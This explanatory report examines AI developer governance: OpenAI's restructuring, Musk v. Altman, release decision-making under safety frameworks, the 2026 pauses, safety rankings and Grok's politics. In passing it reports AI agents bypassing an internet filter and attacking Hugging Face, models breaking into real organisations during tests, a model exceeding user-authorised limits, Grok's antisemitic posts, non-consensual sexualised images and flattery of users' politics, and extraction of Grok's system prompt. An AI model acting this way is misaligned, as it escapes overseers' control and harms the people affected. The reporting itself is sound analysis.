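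The memorandum required OpenAI to appoint, within a year, a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on the company's board as well. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a scorecard by critics of the company, calls this the bare minimum. It also says the memorandum obliges the Foundation to staff its safety committee properly. The memorandum contains no such requirement, but it entitles the Foundation to people and resources from the company free of charge, so a shortage of staff would be hard to excuse.

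### Musk v. Altman

Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. He sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that case, and sued again in federal court that August. He accused Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of "stealing a charity".

| Claim | Against | What Musk argued | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | They took his gifts for a charitable purpose and used them for another | Too late: any harm came before August 2021 |
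| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | They profited unfairly from those gifts | Too late: any harm came before August 2022 |
| Aiding the breach of trust | Microsoft | It knowingly helped them | Too late: any harm came before November 2021 |
| Fraud | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | They promised a nonprofit while planning something else | Survived a ruling in May 2025, but the jury did not decide it |
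| False advertising; breach of fiduciary duty | OpenAI and its leaders | They misled the public and failed in their duties | The judge removed both in May 2025 |

The attorney general normally enforces a charitable trust, and donors usually have no say in how a charity spends their money once they have given it. Musk named California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as a party to his lawsuit against OpenAI. Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him from the case, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025), and later declined to join on Musk's side. Musk therefore had to show that he had standing, meaning a right of his own to sue. OpenAI pointed out that he had given through an intermediary, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, let the case go to trial.

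A gift creates a charitable trust if the donor and the charity both understood that the money was for a particular purpose. Musk had no signed contract requiring OpenAI to remain purely a nonprofit. He relied instead on its founding documents, emails and conversations. According to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026), OpenAI's lawyers said that there had never been a binding agreement and that developing advanced AI cost more than donors would give.

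Musk's lawyers emphasized Brockman's private diary, where he wrote in November 2017 about what he and Ilya Sutskever "truly want". They said it showed that the co-founders secretly planned to make OpenAI a for-profit company. In *The truth Elon left out*, OpenAI replies that Musk had never treated it as an independent nonprofit, and that in early 2017 he had its researchers help with Tesla's self-driving software. In early 2018 Musk himself proposed taking a majority stake in a for-profit OpenAI or folding it into Tesla. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that Musk had never told him that Microsoft's investments broke any commitment.

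On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the case. The filing deadlines depended on when Musk knew, or should have known, about OpenAI's move toward profit. He had complained publicly in 2020 that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI, which made it hard to argue that he found out later.

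Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) describes a separate appeal to the same court by xAI, over trade secrets about data centres.

### Musk's own company and the merits of his argument

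xAI dropped its public mission between Musk's first suit against OpenAI and his second. He was accusing a rival of abandoning its mission for money while his own company gave up its mission and said nothing. At the trial he was also asked whether xAI had used OpenAI's models to train Grok, and he answered "Partly". He would have gained as a competitor if the court had broken up OpenAI's structure. He did ask in April 2026 that any damages go to OpenAI's nonprofit, but he also asked for Altman's removal from the board, which would have helped xAI whoever received the money.

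All this is a good reason to doubt that Musk was the right person to enforce OpenAI's mission, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke the law. OpenAI accepted gifts as a charity, while xAI raised its money from investors who expected a profit, so xAI took nothing from donors when it dropped its mission.

OpenAI has sometimes treated these two questions as one. Its letter to Bonta was supposed to answer a coalition of California charities, but Obsolete counted Musk's name in it nearly twenty times. The charities had no stake in xAI, and neither did the twelve former OpenAI employees who told the court in 2025 that the company had abandoned its nonprofit roots.

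Part of Musk's argument seems wrong. A charity may own a business, and OpenAI could hardly have paid for its computers with donations alone. His $38 million also helped to create a charity whose stake in the business is worth thousands of times that amount, which makes it hard to call the outcome theft.

A narrower version of the argument is stronger. The Foundation gave up its claim to the largest possible profits, and nearly all the directors who governed it also governed the company that gained from the exchange. Some had other interests in OpenAI's business. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman holds more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. He, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all own shares in Cerebras, a chipmaker that won a $20 billion contract from OpenAI about two months after the memorandum.

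OpenAI's best defense is that two attorneys general examined the conversion for about a year and did not object. One of them, Kathy Jennings of Delaware, hired her own lawyers and the investment bank Moelis as an independent financial adviser. That review makes it unlikely that the Foundation was plainly cheated, but neither the review nor the jury's verdict settled whether the Foundation could have got more with directors who served only its interests.

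### Who can delete the mission

In Delaware, shareholders can end a company's public benefit status with a majority of the votes, unless its charter requires more, but the board must first propose the change. At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1% might be enough to win the shareholder vote, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors who would have to propose the change. A listed company must also describe such a proposal to its shareholders before they vote, so Anthropic could not drop its mission as quietly as xAI did.

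OpenAI can delete the public-benefit mission from its charter only with the Foundation's written approval and three weeks' notice to California. Because the Foundation's board overlaps heavily with the company's, the notice may be a more useful protection than the approval.

A controlling shareholder who can replace the board can also remove a mission from the charter. If SpaceX adopted a safety mission, Musk could install directors willing to propose its removal and then approve the change with his own votes. While the mission remained in place, it could still help him, because the directors could cite it in their defence if investors sued over his decision to delay a profitable model.

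A public-benefit mission could bind a politically prominent leader only if removing it from the company's charter required the consent of someone the leader could not replace. The charter could give a trust or charity the power to block the mission's removal, and let it sue if the directors ignored the mission. xAI's charter is not known to have given anyone this blocking power.

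## Who decides whether a model is safe to train or release

A charter's mission can justify holding back a dangerous model, but developers use their safety frameworks to judge whether a particular model is dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of these frameworks. Their shared elements include capability thresholds (points at which a model could help cause severe harm), security for the model's weights, and safeguards on how people can use the model.

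Most frameworks describe the tests more precisely than who acts on the results. In the hospital example, the outcome depends on who receives the tester's report and whether that person can stop the release.

### From test result to decision

The table shows who has a say at each developer, as far as the published frameworks and outside reviews of them make it clear.

| Developer | Who reviews the tests | Who decides | Who can overrule the decision |
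|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated; in practice Musk |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff | The chief executive or someone he chooses | The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, which can halt a release |
| Anthropic | Staff and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive and that officer | The board, most of which the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects |
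| Google DeepMind | Several internal safety councils | Unclear whether the councils or executives | Google's management |
| Meta | Internal reviewers | Senior executives | Zuckerberg; the framework gives the board no power over releases |

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since June 30, lets the company develop or release a model only if its risks "are determined to be acceptable". It doesn't identify who makes that determination. It mentions "risk owners" who watch for incidents, but gives them no job titles and no stated power to stop a release. The tester could report her finding, but she couldn't learn from the framework who would act on it. In practice the decision is Musk's unless he has delegated it.

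The framework also gives outsiders less to check than an earlier version did. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) set numerical limits, one of which allowed xAI to release a model that lied in just under half the cases in a test of honesty. That was a low standard, but anyone with access to the model could check whether xAI had met it. The 2026 framework refers to thresholds and "risk tiers" but does not include them.

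Several of its sentences also appear word for word in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, including one about reviewing "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI's framework lists the tiers and gives examples. A model that can attack reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish is in the second of three tiers for cyberattacks. xAI's document mentions tiers but doesn't list any. It isn't clear which company wrote the shared sentences first, or whether both adapted them from another source.

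At OpenAI, the tester's finding would go to the Safety Advisory Group, which recommends what to do. Under the April 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone he appoints then decides and can reject the group's recommendation. The OpenAI Foundation's committee could still halt the release.

These rules are clearest about releases. OpenAI's governance framework covers models used only inside the company "in some cases", although the company's own staff and systems are exposed to new models first. OpenAI acknowledged in a survey that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad internal use. As written, xAI's rule is broader because it applies to development as well as release.

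Anthropic has a named officer for decisions about whether a model is safe to train or release. Jared Kaplan, who took the post in 2024, is also a co-founder, so the person best placed to challenge Dario Amodei is one of his closest colleagues. Google DeepMind's framework refers to several safety councils. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which Future of Life Institute grades nine AI companies, reports that its reviewers could not tell which councils could halt a release without executives' agreement.

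### Grok 4 and the reports that followed

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), the company promised an updated version within three months, but took six. The draft applied only to future models "not currently in development", which may have excluded Grok 4.

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, without a model card, the report in which developers normally publish the results of their safety tests. The company said it had carried out internal evaluations. A week later it still had not published them, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Other developers had drawn criticism for publishing such reports late, but xAI seemed to have skipped the report altogether.

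xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) appeared on August 20, six weeks after the release. The first final framework came out the same day, so xAI had released its most capable model with only a draft in place. Neither document could affect that decision, and neither revealed who had made it.

xAI has since published more, and sooner. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) linked its tests for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation to the framework. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, from July 2026, has sections on cyberattacks, biology and AI research. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* carries the date of the model's release, August 12, though the company corrected some of the safety results five days later.

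LatchBio, an outside company, tested whether Grok 4.6 would refuse disguised requests for dangerous biological work while still helping with routine research. The version xAI was then serving to users scored better than any other model LatchBio had tested, and much better than earlier versions of Grok 4.6, so the safeguards had improved. But if customers had been using one of the weaker versions since launch, xAI released the model before it had finished making it safe.

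xAI released Grok 4.7 on September 21 and included refusals in its announcement. It claimed record results on LatchBio's test and on HackerBench, which measures whether a model blocks malicious hacking requests (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). The company reported that the model let through 3.3% of potentially dangerous requests on HackerBench (UNIAN, *Компанія Ілона Маска випустила свою найпотужнішу мовну модель Grok 4.7*).

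Unlike in July 2025, buyers and regulators can now see test results at about the time of a release. The results show how the model behaves under test, but neither they nor the June framework shows what result would have led xAI to delay the release or who would have ordered the delay.

### xAI's safety staff

In February 2026, former employees told The Verge that xAI's safety team had effectively stopped functioning. Musk replied on X that safety was everyone's job at the company, and dismissed the idea of a powerless department that existed to reassure outsiders.

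He has a point about powerless departments. A safety team whose reports nobody has to read may be worse than none, because it lets executives believe that someone else is dealing with the problem. Engineers who build a system also understand it better than reviewers who see it a week before launch.

At Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, specific people must declare their own systems ready before a launch, and any of them can stop the countdown. The Federal Aviation Administration also has to license the flight. A company can make safety everyone's job and still give a few people this power, but the first doesn't replace the second. xAI's framework could similarly list the people who must agree before a release.

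xAI's founders were leaving at the same time. Half of the twelve had gone once Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba left in February, and all the others except Musk had reportedly left by the end of March. Few of them gave safety as a reason. Igor Babuschkin, who left in August 2025, said he wanted to fund AI safety research, but did not accuse xAI of neglecting it. The departures are therefore weak evidence about xAI's safety work, though they removed most of the people with enough standing to argue with Musk.

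The former employees' claims are stronger evidence but still limited, since the employees were anonymous and may have had grievances. xAI's *Trust & Safety* web page states that the company tests models throughout development and actively hires safety researchers. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team as of early June. The better refusal results since then suggest that xAI was working on safeguards by the summer, regardless of what happened in February.

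New Mexico sued Musk and xAI on December 1 over sexual images that Grok generated. The state alleges that they deployed Grok despite repeated warnings from employees, testers and users, according to Anews' *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026). No court has tested the allegation. If the case gets far enough for New Mexico to obtain internal messages, they could show who received the warnings and who decided to deploy Grok anyway.

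### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its first framework, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The company removed that promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It offered regular risk reports and a published safety roadmap instead.

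Anthropic defends the change by arguing that a pause by one careful developer might achieve little, because its rivals would keep training, customers would move to them, and the companies least worried about safety would end up with the most capable models. Kaplan made a similar argument to Time when the policy came out. Withdrawing a promise openly is also arguably better than breaking it under pressure later.

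However, the original promise was useful because it did not depend on anyone else. Suppose two developers each promise to pause if the other does, and both find a dangerous capability in the same month. Each sees the other still training and carries on without breaking its promise. An unconditional promise by either developer would have required both to pause, though it would have put the company that made it at some disadvantage.

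Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". In 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the option of slowing or pausing, but only if competitors in several countries did so on the same verifiable terms.

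The episode also bears on how far Anthropic's unusual structure can constrain the company. The earlier policy required the board's approval for changes, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. No director or trustee is publicly known to have objected to removing the pledge. They may have found the argument for removing it persuasive, and a trust that agrees with management has not necessarily failed. But the company was able to withdraw its most important safety promise without any outsider's consent.

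### The pauses and delays of 2026

Several developers did hold back training or releases later in the year. Grok 4 is in the table for comparison.

| Decision | Trigger | Who decided | Board's known role | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI releases Grok 4, July 2025 | None reported beyond the planned launch | Not disclosed | None | Safety results six weeks later |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August 2026 | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Management; no individual identified | None | A public announcement and incident report |
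| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments, summer 2026 | Followed break-ins by its models during tests | Management; no individual identified | None | A company post on August 31 |
| OpenAI stops more training and testing, September 2026 | An agent got around internet restrictions | Management; no individual identified | None | A company report |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor results in internal safety tests | Not disclosed | None | Press reports |
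| Meta delays a Muse model, disclosed September 2026 | Safety and security concerns | Not disclosed | None | Remarks by Zuckerberg |

In August, OpenAI put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning for models it was preparing to release. In this stage of training, a model improves by trial and error. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On September 20, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

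In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had paused external cybersecurity evaluations and stopped using its higher-risk training environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks. A month earlier, it had revealed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

In these cases the companies acted after their safeguards had failed and a model had done something it should not have done, so managers had an obvious reason to stop. Stopping was still costly, and a company that ignored such incidents would be much worse. But these decisions are weak evidence of what the same managers would do if a test result were worrying and no incident had occurred.

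GPT-6.1 Astra is the better test of a framework. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits its users had authorised, and OpenAI dropped the public release planned for October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is close to the hospital example with a good ending, because somebody found the problem before the model was released. OpenAI was under intense scrutiny by then, with regulators investigating the Hugging Face attack, so its management may have been more cautious than usual.

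Meta's delay is harder to assess. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg cited the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together. Meta may well have delayed the launch out of sincere concern for safety, but the only person known to have described the delay is Zuckerberg, who benefits from citing it.

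xAI is not publicly known to have held back a finished model on safety grounds. It may have done so privately, or its models may not have given it reason to. None of the companies has published a decision with the details that Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for, including the name of the person who stopped the model and a number that outsiders can measure.

According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model on national security grounds in June 2026, within days of its public release. Anthropic's framework had allowed the release, and the department overruled the company without using any of the company's procedures.

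### How outsiders grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest comparison of AI companies' safety practices. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Musk gave it $10 million in 2015 and signed its 2023 letter calling for a pause in training more powerful AI systems. For the index, seven outside experts grade each company from A to F in six areas, using 37 indicators. The institute averages the experts' grades in each area, then averages the areas to get an overall grade.

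These are the July 2026 results for the five developers compared here:

| Developer | Overall score | Governance and accountability | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C- | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | C- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | F | D | F |

Three of the four indicators in the governance grade cover whistleblowing, and only one covers the company's legal structure and mandate, so the grade has less to do with boards than its name suggests. Anthropic and OpenAI have published whistleblowing policies. Meta has a reasonable policy, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising it.

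The reviewers considered decision rules under safety frameworks instead. They credited Anthropic for its Responsible Scaling Officer and its commitments to outside review. They criticised OpenAI for letting executives override the Safety Advisory Group, and Meta for giving its board no power over releases. They found that xAI "lacks a defined decision-making authority, and any advisory, audit, or oversight body".

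A second assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), covers only what companies have promised in writing. It scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The governance criteria concern who makes decisions, who can challenge them, internal and external audit, board oversight, the company's attitude to risk, and openness.

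The median governance score was 20%, while a company that copied the best existing practice on every governance criterion would score 75%. That gap is wider than in any other part of the study. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in detail, and seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Most large companies already have an audit department, and setting one up doesn't require new research, as testing AI models for deception does.

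Stelling and colleagues also found that many companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including a pause, and did not make clear who made the final decision. California law may encourage such vague wording. The state can fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, so a company that publishes a precise threshold takes a legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids.

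The two assessments are not independent. Stelling and her co-authors worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, and the institute used SaferAI's indicators in its own framework grades, though its reviewers did the scoring. Both assessments must also rely mainly on what companies publish. The institute says it often cannot tell a company with poor practices from one that keeps good practices private.

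Five of the nine companies in the index answered the institute's survey, and those five took the top five places. xAI had answered the survey for every previous edition but not this one, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Some of the fall probably reflects worse conduct, since Grok's harmful images counted against xAI, but some may only reflect the unanswered survey. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before xAI published its latest framework and the model cards for Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7. The institute's complaint that xAI published no data on AI research capabilities may therefore be out of date, though its complaint about decision-making authority still applies.

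### Whether ownership explains the grades

Ranking the five developers by grade gives almost the same order as ranking them by how easily someone else could remove their leaders. Anthropic and OpenAI, where a separate body chooses most or all of the board, rank highest. Google DeepMind is third, followed by Meta and then xAI, whose leaders control the votes.

The pattern does not depend on the governance grade, which partly measures structure. Averaging the other five published grades gives the same order, and so does leaving out information sharing, the area that most directly rewards publication.

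Five companies can be ranked in 120 ways, so a perfect match would be impressive if someone had predicted it, but it is much less impressive when the explanation comes after the grades. The reviewers also knew which company they were grading, so a reviewer who admired Anthropic's trust might have read its other documents more generously. Readers cannot check how far the reviewers agreed because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

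The graders may also have known little about ownership. The evidence that the Future of Life Institute gave them for the previous edition described Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation at length. Its entry for Meta was only "For-profit company", and its entry for Google DeepMind added only that it was part of Google. Neither entry listed who held the votes. A reviewer using this evidence could therefore reward an unusual structure, but could not tell a company whose founder held a majority of the votes from one with an ordinary board.

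Other differences between the companies could produce the same ranking. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, then created both the trust and the detailed framework. Their convictions may explain both the trust and the high grades, in which case giving another company the same trust would change little. Anthropic also sells mainly to businesses, which often ask for safety documents before they buy. Google has far more lawyers and compliance staff than xAI, which was founded in 2023. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose founder rarely speaks in public, scored below xAI, so a company can earn a failing grade without a politically prominent leader.

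Changes within one company are more informative, because its culture and history stay roughly the same. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the two latest editions, while Zuckerberg kept the same control. xAI fell three places, although Musk controlled it before and after SpaceX bought it. Anthropic weakened its pledge while its trust was in place. Ownership alone cannot explain any of these changes.

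A controlling founder's choices may vary more because fewer people can block changes, good or bad. xAI's record is consistent with this. Between July 2025 and September 2026, it went from publishing no safety results at a model's release to advertising them, while the same man remained in control. Much of the 2026 framework's vocabulary comes from the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, and the December 2025 version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), states that it complies with California's law. Legal requirements probably account for part of the improvement, but they have not yet led xAI to disclose who can stop a release.

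## How a leader's opinions reach the model: the case of Grok

xAI has not disclosed who can stop a release, but Elon Musk has announced some changes to Grok himself. In 2025 a user asked the chatbot to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix that by morning". The answer then became "low fertility rates", which is one of his own main worries, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

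### Five routes into a model

A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in a large body of text. Staff then train it on examples of good answers, and raters rank its attempts so that further training can favour the kind they prefer. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, points out that this requires rules about what makes a good answer to a political question. Somebody has to decide which questions have a right answer and whose views deserve a hearing. After training, the developer can add a system prompt (standing instructions placed before each conversation), connect the model to a search engine, and block some requests.

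A leader's opinions can enter at any of these points:

| Route | How the opinion gets in | Time to take effect | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Staff choose, filter or rewrite the text the model learns from | Months | Very little |
| Raters' instructions | Guidelines tell raters which answers to prefer | Weeks or months | Mostly leaks |
| System prompt | A sentence tells the model what to assume or avoid | Hours | The wording, if the developer publishes it |
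| Retrieval | The model looks up the leader's posts before it answers | As soon as he posts | The searches, if the product displays them |
| Product rules | Staff decide which features to offer and which requests to refuse | Hours or days | How the product behaves |

Musk has also shown interest in slower ways of shaping Grok, through its training. In June 2025 he wrote that xAI would use Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then train a new model on the result, though it isn't clear whether xAI ever did. In February 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI's training documents included instructions for raters to watch for "woke ideology", and PolitiFact describes programmers working under Musk's direction to remove it from Grok's replies. Musk has testified that xAI partly used OpenAI's models to train Grok, so Grok may also have picked up some of OpenAI's judgments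 along with its skills.

The system prompt is the cheapest route. One added sentence can change millions of conversations the same afternoon, and nobody has to retrain anything.

### Three episodes with Grok's instructions

In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok 3's system prompt to ignore all sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, the co-founder who then led xAI's engineering, said that an employee had added it without asking anyone, that code reviewers had missed it, and that Musk was not involved. xAI removed the instruction once users pointed it out. Nobody has published a count of the answers it affected.

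Babuschkin's account is plausible, but it doesn't make the episode harmless, because an employee who knows what the owner dislikes can write such a line without being told to.

On May 14, 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory that Musk, who grew up there, has often raised. Grok had contradicted him on the subject a month earlier. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt and fixed it within hours. A staff member had acted alone, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. xAI did not name the person or say how many replies there were. It began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and promised to review changes to them more strictly.

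Within three months, two people each apparently changed what Grok told the public on a political subject without a colleague's approval. Both edits suited Musk's known views or his reputation. No public evidence shows that he asked for either.

Musk did ask for the next change. In June 2025, Grok told a user that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier than left-wing violence, and Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media". On July 4, he announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. That weekend, the company added instructions to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims, according to Political Wire's *Musk's AI Model Updated to Be More 'Politically Incorrect'* (2025).

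On July 8 Grok's account on X praised Adolf Hitler, used the name "MechaHitler" and singled out Jewish surnames. X deleted many of the posts, and xAI stopped the bot's text replies that evening and removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims. In its apology a few days later, xAI instead blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot, which had brought back old instructions. These told Grok to be unafraid of offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering, so extremist posts drew extremist replies. xAI said the update had been live for 16 hours but did not say who had made it. Musk said that Grok had been too eager to please its users.

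The two explanations can both be right, since the new instruction and the old ones pushed Grok in the same direction. But by July 15, The Decoder reports, xAI had restored the new line about politically incorrect claims, so it evidently did not consider that line the main problem.

### Grok 4's searches for Musk's views

xAI released Grok 4 the day after the antisemitic posts. Users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before giving its own. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this on his first attempt, as he recounts in Willison (2025), *Grok*. He asked which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and demanded a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, noted that his stance "could provide context, given his influence", and answered "Israel".

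When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked Grok about the same conflict, 54 of its 64 citations concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). Other testers saw Grok search for Musk's views on abortion and immigration. In a report carried by SpaceDaily, however, the news agency AFP found that Grok mentioned Musk on some questions but not on most. When asked about New York's mayoral election, it checked the polls, searched for Musk's posts, and wrote that one candidate's plans could conflict with "Elon's vision".

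Willison found no instruction from xAI telling Grok to look for Musk's opinion. He got Grok to print its system prompt and search instructions, and neither mentioned Musk. When he asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok ran several general searches and produced a long comparison of both sides. He guessed that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, so a request for its own opinion led it to look for Musk's.

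xAI gave much the same explanation on July 15. It added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A separate instruction, which Willison (2025) also recorded, told the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity. Both fixes used the system prompt to hold back a tendency that came from training, so the tendency may still have been there underneath.

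### The sexualised images

Product rules did more measurable harm than any of these instructions. Musk had marketed Grok as willing to answer questions that other chatbots refused, and in the summer of 2025 xAI launched an image generator with a "Spicy" mode that allowed nudity. In late December, X users increasingly replied to women's photographs with requests such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok publicly posted the altered pictures without the women's consent.

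Several groups tried to measure the scale:

- An analysis of 20,000 images from December 25 to January 1 found that about 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.
- A count over 24 hours on January 5 and 6 found about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. At that rate, Grok would have made a million in just over six days.
- AI Forensics, a nonprofit in Paris, examined 800 items from Grok's separate website and app. Almost 10% appeared to show very young people in sexual activity.

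By January 22, 2026, The New York Times (2026) was reporting estimates of millions of images within days.

X said that anyone who asked Grok for illegal material would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This held users responsible for pictures that the company's own system had made. Musk said on January 14 that he knew of no naked images of minors, "literally zero".

xAI applied its fixes in stages. On January 9 it limited Grok's image replies on X to paying subscribers, but anyone could still use X's editing button or Grok's own site. On January 14 it announced that X users could no longer put real people in revealing clothing, yet verified users still could afterwards. In March it restricted the whole image generator to subscribers. People were still using Grok to make sexual deepfakes in June, by which time several governments had blocked or investigated it.

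xAI has not disclosed who set the original rules. CNN reported in January, citing one unnamed source, that Musk had told staff he was unhappy about restrictions on the image generator. If that is accurate, the leader's taste shaped the product without anyone writing an opinion into the model. New Mexico's lawsuit over the images could reveal more.

### Measuring Grok's politics

In December 2023 the researcher David Rozado gave an early version of Grok a standard political questionnaire and placed it slightly further left than ChatGPT. Musk promised to act immediately to move Grok closer to neutral.

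Reporters at the New York Times later tested the effect of xAI's changes by asking Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, under system prompts that xAI had used at different dates. By July 11, 2025, more than half the answers had moved right, mostly on government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

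That test is the best evidence that instructions mattered, because it compared the instructions directly. A version without xAI's editorial instructions, sold to businesses, gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. But the test used only 41 questions, and some answers moved left after Musk had demanded the opposite, which suggests that system prompts control a model's answers imprecisely.

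Timoneda tested whether a chatbot's answers depend on who is asking. He ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. In each, a pretend user revealed his politics while chatting about a subject, asked a direct question, and then pressed twice for an answer. Two AI judges scored the replies. On abortion, a score of 0 meant that it should always be illegal and 10 meant that it should always be legal.

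Grok usually declined to take a side on abortion. When Grok 3 did answer, in conversations from February 2026, it agreed with almost everyone. Its answers averaged 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones, with higher scores meaning less restrictive positions. Grok 4.3, tested in July, gave liberals answers scoring between 3.9 and 4.7, moderate conservatives 3.6 and strong conservatives 0.8. It had stopped agreeing with liberals but still agreed with conservatives. Its answers to moderate conservatives had become less restrictive, so the shift was not entirely to the right.

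An ordinary bias score would have missed the change. If refusals count as neutral, the average went only from 5.1 to 4.7.

On climate change, Grok 4.3 scored 9.6 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when given no information about the user. With strongly sceptical users, its score dropped to 6.8. Roughly a quarter of its answers to sceptics endorsed their view outright and described the warming as mostly natural. The systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral stayed above 9.8 with the same users.

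Timoneda cautions that the abortion results rest on the minority of questions that Grok answered, and that the comparison between versions used one AI judge and older conversations that he had not planned as part of the study. He also couldn't tell whether xAI had intended the change. His result raises the possibility that Grok's later lean comes partly from training, since the version without editorial instructions had looked fairly neutral a year before, but the two tests used different questions.

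Other comparisons also put Grok to the right of its rivals. *PoliticsBench* (2026) ran eight models through 20 role-playing scenarios and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. Grok's average of −7.8 was the closest to the centre, and its scores varied so widely between scenarios that this average is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

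*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared six models' positions on 107 proposals from Sweden's election and found that Grok's correlated least with the others'. Grok often differed only in degree. For example, it supported life sentences for teenagers more strongly (+1.07) than the other models did (+0.36). On a third legal gender, Grok and the other models took opposite sides. Grok's average correlation with the others was still 0.63, so they ranked many of the proposals similarly.

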